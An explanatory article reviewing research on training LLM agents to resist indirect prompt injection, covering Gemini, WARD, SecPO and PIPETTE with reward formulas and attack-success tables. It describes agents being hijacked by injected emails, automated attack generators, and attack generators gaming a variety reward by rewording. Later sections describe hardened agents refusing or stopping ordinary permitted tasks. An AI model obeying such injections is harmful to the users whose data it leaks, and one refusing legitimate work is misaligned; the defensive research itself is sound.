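In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise new emails. One email comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the user's private messages. The assistant should ignore this instruction and summarise the emails.

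### Behaviour as the label

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, express the desired response as a reward:

$$r = u\,(1 - a)$$

Here u is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, a is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task, and each is 0 otherwise. The agent gets the reward only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the injection. If it stops work because something looks suspicious, it gets 0, the same as a hijacked agent. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, where the user asks for something harmful, but in a prompt injection attack the user has done nothing wrong and still needs the task done.

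An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of 0%, so researchers report two other figures as well. Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks on which the agent still does what the user asked, and clean utility is the share of tasks it completes when there is no attack.

Developers seldom write out the correct behaviour by hand. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) runs the undefended model on a clean input, then uses its response as the target when the same input contains an injection. The target is an inherited label, with the clean input as the seed. Chen and colleagues note that this training does not correct errors the undefended model already makes.

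### Checking examples without a distance

Text hidden in an email, however long, can't change what the user asked for, so distance from the seed is weak evidence of whether the inherited behaviour is still correct.

A limit on changed words can keep examples whose labels have changed and discard useful ones. Suppose a user asks when a meeting starts, and an email gives the time as 3 pm. Changing the 3 to a 4 edits only one character but changes the correct answer. If an attack instead adds 200 words telling the agent to delete the user's calendar, the correct answer is still 3 pm.

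Developers instead check whether the attack succeeded. In a simulated environment, a program can inspect what the agent did. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model calls the function the attacker wanted, with the private data in the right format.

Attack success is harder to check when the output is ordinary text. One standard test pairs each injection with a word that should appear only if the model followed it. Chen and colleagues showed that simple word matching was unreliable because it found "cat" inside "indicate". They also asked three language models, three times each, whether the attack had succeeded, and counted a success only if all nine answers agreed. When they read 1,024 responses themselves, they found that word matching had wrongly reported 67 successes and the nine-answer rule had made no errors. A training loop that relied on word matching would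 count such correct responses as failures.

A successful attack can still be a bad training example, because the agent is right to follow inserted text that asks for something the user wanted anyway. Keeping only successful attacks favours such cases, just as keeping only images that fool a good classifier favours mislabelled digits. Developers also need a validator to check that the text is an attack.

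### One batch for Gemini

Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used attacks on earlier models to prepare Gemini 2.5. They built the training data in three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to invented private information.
2. Run automated attacks, and keep the injections that make the model try to leak the information.
3. Produce a safe response to each one. The researchers added a warning against sharing private information to the model's input and kept the responses in which the attack failed.

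A second model then filtered the safe responses. It received the user's request and the response but not the untrusted data, so an injection could not influence it directly. It rejected any response that the request did not explain.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no written responses. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the success rates of three attacks, each re-optimised against each model. Tree search and actor-critic produce injections in ordinary language, while beam search produces strings of random tokens.

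| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but tree search still hijacked the model nearly every time through the calendar tool. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability reduced the gains against ordinary-language attacks. They had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

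The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive attacks.

### WARD's two loops

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate guard model. The guard reads the user's task, the web page's code and a screenshot, and classifies whether the page contains an attack, so its output is again a label. Its two versions have 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters and run alongside the agent without slowing it down.

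Training starts with about 177,600 fixed examples, roughly half of them malicious. The next 21,000 examples include attacks aimed at the guard itself. After that, an inner loop generates new attacks:

1. An attacker model receives a page, a user task and a goal, and writes an injection.
2. A validator, also a language model, discards the injection unless it serves the goal, fits the page and is really malicious.
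3. The guard examines the page. If it misses the attack, the example goes into the training set.
4. If the guard catches the attack, the attacker model tries again, up to five times in all, using a record of what failed.

The outer loop retrains the guard on a mix of the attacks it missed and harmless pages. The guard receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and the right location of the attack, 0.5 for the right verdict alone, and 0 for a wrong verdict. The inner loop then runs against the retrained guard on other sites. Cao and colleagues ran three such cycles.

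The validator protects the labels, as a distance cutoff does in other methods. Without it, if the attacker model drifted into writing harmless text, the loop would train the guard to classify that text as malicious. The loop does not check whether an agent would have followed the injection, so some examples may be malicious in intent but harmless in practice.

Cao and colleagues compared the guards with and without this adaptive stage, allowing ten attempts per test case. Adding the stage reduced the share of cases in which an attack got through from 28.75% to 5.62% for the smaller guard and from 21.88% to 3.12% for the larger one. The test sites were new, but the attacks came from the same loop and attacker model as the training examples.

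A further test of the finished guards used a different attack method and a different attacker model. Attacks succeeded in 3.23% of 1,700 cases for the smaller guard and 3.08% for the larger one, compared with 45.7% to 92.2% for three other defences. The test did not include versions of the guards from before adaptive training, so it doesn't show how much the two loops contributed.

### SecPO's fresh attacks

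Chen and colleagues generate new attacks at every training step, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. For each example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and a judge model scores how closely each response follows the injected instruction. The next round starts from the highest-scoring injection. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the researchers keep the highest-scoring injection and update the weights of the model in training.

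Like PGD with projection, this method produces one example per seed, whether or not the attack succeeds, but it uses the judge's score instead of a gradient. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

They also changed the loss. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer a good response to a bad one without moving too far from a reference model. Here the good response, y⁺, carries out the user's task, and the bad one, y⁻, carries out the attacker's. With some rearrangement, the loss is

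$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x_{\text{ref}})}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right]$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π₀ is the undefended model, σ is the function that squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. DPO gives the undefended model the injected input, so x_ref is x_inj. SecPO gives it the clean input.

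Suppose the undefended model gives the bad response a log-probability 40 units higher than the good one when the input contains the injection, and 60 units lower when the input is clean. Partway through training, the new model gives the two responses equal probability.

- Under DPO, m = 0.1 × (0 + 40) = 4. The loss is about 0.02, so training hardly changes the model further.
- Under SecPO, m = 0.1 × (0 − 60) = −6. The loss is about 6, and training continues at almost full strength.

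DPO trains the model little further once it has moved far from a reference that was easy to hijack. SecPO instead compares the trained model with the undefended model's behavior without an attack.

The table separates the effect of the attacks from that of the loss. It gives success rates on 1,024 test inputs for three adaptive attacks not used in training. Two are searches with up to 800 attempts per input. The third is an attacker model trained against each defended model and allowed ten attempts.

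| Training | Llama 8B: genetic search | Llama 8B: tree search | Llama 8B: trained attacker | Qwen 27B: genetic search | Qwen 27B: tree search | Qwen 27B: trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Template attacks, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Optimised attacks, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
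| Optimised attacks, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped on both models. The genetic and tree searches resemble the training attack, since all three use a language model to rewrite injections from feedback. The trained attacker works differently, so the low figures against it are stronger evidence of transfer.

Every training example was a single request with some accompanying data, and none involved an agent using tools, but the training still helped agents resist attacks. On 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, genetic search with up to 800 attempts hijacked the undefended 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 81.3% of the time and the SecPO version 8.8% of the time. Training on template attacks lowered the rate only to 78.8%.

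### Reusing attacks on a larger model

Chen and colleagues optimised injections only against the Llama model. They saved these and trained the larger Qwen model on the fixed set, which took seven hours on eight processors.

This worked much better than the earlier results on fixed batches and transferred images would suggest. A likely reason is that injections in readable language exploit tendencies that many language models share, whereas a pattern of pixel changes fits one set of weights. Some of the benefit was probably still lost in the transfer. Training on the optimised attacks with DPO cut the success rate of genetic search by 60 percentage points on Llama and 33 on Qwen, although the two models also differ in other ways.

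To isolate the value of the saved attacks, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they replaced only the injections in the training set of SecOPD, a training method from another project. The success rate of genetic search fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. On 1,838 simulated agent cases with fixed injections, the attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

### More successful attacks, weaker defence

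SecPO's results show the value of stronger attacks. To test whether an attack generator that succeeds more often also produces better training data, He and colleagues used two published generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write injections that work.

Both generators attacked undefended models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The gap was much smaller against Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 25.18%.

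The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy what the undefended model does on clean inputs. Reinforcement learning gives the model the reward r for its own actions. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using one fixed attack and two adaptive ones with up to about 250 attempts per task. None of these attacks had supplied training examples. The table gives the highest of the three success rates, with the number of hijacked tasks in brackets.

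| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the larger collection did harm comes mainly from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, where the gap was eight tasks. The evidence that the extra successes did little good is clearer. PISmith had succeeded on twice as many practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, but this gained at most one task in any setup.

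He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on them. They describe the results as a stress test on known weak spots, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. The table lists each attack's success rate separately, so the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attacks succeeded could be higher than the figures shown.

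### Distance as a reward for variety

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a lack of variety. A generator earns its reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds one way to mislead the agent, it tends to reuse that method across tasks. Because of this problem, called mode collapse, an agent may train on thousands of versions of one trick and learn to resist only that trick.

Both generators have a way to encourage varied attacks. PISmith earns a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to work. RL-Hammer can earn a reward for injections that share few words with each other or have embeddings far apart. This reward uses embedding distance to push examples away from each other, whereas a text cutoff uses it to keep examples close to their seed.

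Rewording can satisfy this reward because the embedding reflects the whole text, and the trick may be a small part of it. As a rough model, suppose that an injection's embedding is the sum of one part for its trick and another for everything else. Injection A contains only the trick. Injection B uses the same trick and adds unrelated material, which contributes a part twice as long and at right angles. Then

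$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.45$$

and the distance between the two, with embeddings scaled to length 1, is √(2 − 2 × 0.45), or about 1.05. Two texts with nothing in common would be about 1.41 apart. Injection B therefore earns most of the available reward for variety, although an agent that resists A's trick has little to learn from it. RL-Hammer's developers reported this kind of behaviour themselves. Their generator met the variety reward by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

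PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, rewards new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The method then condenses the descriptions into 32 recurring strategies. A second language model grades how fully the known strategies explain a new injection, and the grade E runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The reward for variety is

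$$c = a\,(1 - E)$$

where a is 1 if the attack succeeded. A successful attack with a grade of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a grade of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, so the generator can't profit from original nonsense. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier ones, which stops the generator from returning to an old trick.

This generator succeeded on 70.54% of the practice tasks against Qwen3-4B and 41.07% against Llama. Training on its attacks also gave the lowest attack success rate in all four setups. The highest attack success rate with reinforcement learning was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama, and with supervised fine-tuning it was 2.5% and 5.0%.

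He and colleagues also measured how well each collection's strategies explained the injections in an attack not used in training. On Qwen3-4B, the average grade levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. PISmith's grade stagnated or fell after the first few rounds. These results fit the explanation that narrow coverage contributes to the gap, but no one has checked the grader against human judgement. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest on both models, and the generators sampled attacks differently. He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

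### Adaptive attacks on hardened agents

The full PIPETTE method also changes how the agent trains. The table gives success rates for the two adaptive attacks on the same 40 tasks. Meta-SecAlign trains on template attacks, and SecPO improved on it.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
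| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Developer's own training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The Llama rows provide little evidence about robustness, because tree search hijacked the undefended model on only three of 40 tasks. The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model, and He and colleagues say that attacks with a larger budget may succeed more often.

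Attack success rates depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker would hijack about 22% of tasks with 250 attempts and about 55% with 800. The 10% that PIPETTE allowed in at most about 250 attempts is therefore not comparable with the 8.8% that SecPO allowed in 800. The models and tasks also differed.

Chen and colleagues also report that hardening the Qwen agent raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, although the higher figure is based on only seven successes.

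An attack may fail because the search was poor, even if the model is vulnerable. Against Gemini 2.5 with the calendar tool, beam search never succeeded, while tree search succeeded 94.6% of the time.

An adaptive version of a good attack can still fail. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences around Gemini 2.0, such as added warnings and classifiers, with three attacks each. In 8 of the 24 combinations, injections optimised against the undefended model worked better than ones optimised against the defence itself. Shi and colleagues suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause. Testers can look for this by also trying attacks made against other models.

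Tests with fixed attacks can rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to treat a clean prompt and an attacked one alike. One matches the model's written output, and the other matches its internal activations just before it starts to answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, output matching did better against fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for activation matching. An attacker model trained against each defended version succeeded 57.4% of the time against output matching and 37.0% against activation matching. On a small Gemma model, both defences did well against fixed attacks, but neither withstood the trained attacker.

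### The cost in completed tasks

Training against injections can make an agent worse at its ordinary work. He and colleagues measured clean utility on 97 AgentDojo tasks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| Supervised, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| Supervised, PISmith's attacks | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| Supervised, PIPETTE's attacks | 58.76% | 29.90% |
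| Reinforcement, RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| Reinforcement, PISmith's attacks | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| Reinforcement, PIPETTE's attacks | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| Complete PIPETTE method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent finished 15 of the 97 tasks, down from 39. Its attack success rate may be low partly because it did less. Supervised fine-tuning produced lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning in every setup, but it usually reduced task completion more.

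One cause may be that the reward r gives a single score to a whole run, which may contain dozens of steps. The score is the same whether the agent obeyed the attacker or ignored the injection and then stopped too early. The complete PIPETTE method adds a score for each token:

$$r_{\text{tok}} = \log \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

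Developers can calculate this score during training because they planted the injection and know where it is. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.4 when told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when told to follow it, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.4. The agent also learns to check, before each tool call, that the call serves the user's request.

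Adding the token scores to Qwen3-4B's training raised clean utility from 60.82% to 64.95%. Under one fixed attack, the success rate fell from 2.38% to 1.43%, and the share of user tasks completed rose from 56.90% to 58.10%.

An agent may also leave a task unfinished because training has taught it to distrust everything its tools return. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password on its own. The undefended agent fetches the verification code through its tools and changes the password, while the hardened agent stops and asks the user for the code.

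Web pages and tool outputs often contain instructions that the agent needs, such as "enter the code sent to your inbox", so "ignore every instruction in the data" is the wrong label for some training examples. Dhouib and colleagues point out that ordinary defensive training penalises the agent for following bad instructions but gives it much less reason to follow good ones, so the agent can easily learn to ignore them all.

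In one study, the undefended model writes training tasks that require acting on a tool's guidance, solves them, and then writes injections for them. A copy of the model is then trained, on both clean and injected inputs, to match the original's token-by-token predictions on the clean version. On AgentDojo with a Gemma model, this cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Clean utility fell by one point, compared with seven for an earlier method that was equally robust. The study tested only static attacks, so it doesn't show how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts.

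Guards that sit outside the agent can keep it from finishing users' tasks. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, the detector PromptGuard cut the attack's success rate to 0.24%, lower than PIPETTE's 1.43%. But PromptGuard discards any material it flags, including data the agent needs. The agent finished 16.19% of users' tasks with PromptGuard and 58.10% with PIPETTE. False alarms can also make tasks fail when there is no attack. In tests of three agents on 802 ordinary web tasks, WARD's false alarms caused at most 0.38% of the tasks to fail, compared with 5.9% to 11.5% for an earlier guard.

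Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of usefulness from SecPO. The hardened Qwen agent completed 71.7% of tasks that require it to change its plans in response to what it reads, the same as the undefended agent. They think excessive refusals are much of the reason Claude Opus 5.0, a more capable model trained for security, scored only 70.0% on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 83.3%.

The attacks that still succeed against SecPO seldom look like orders, and often present an unauthorised action as a step the user's task requires. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task. To label such examples correctly, developers have to decide which steps the user authorised and which only appear relevant. Chen and colleagues say that training models to make this distinction reliably is still an open problem.
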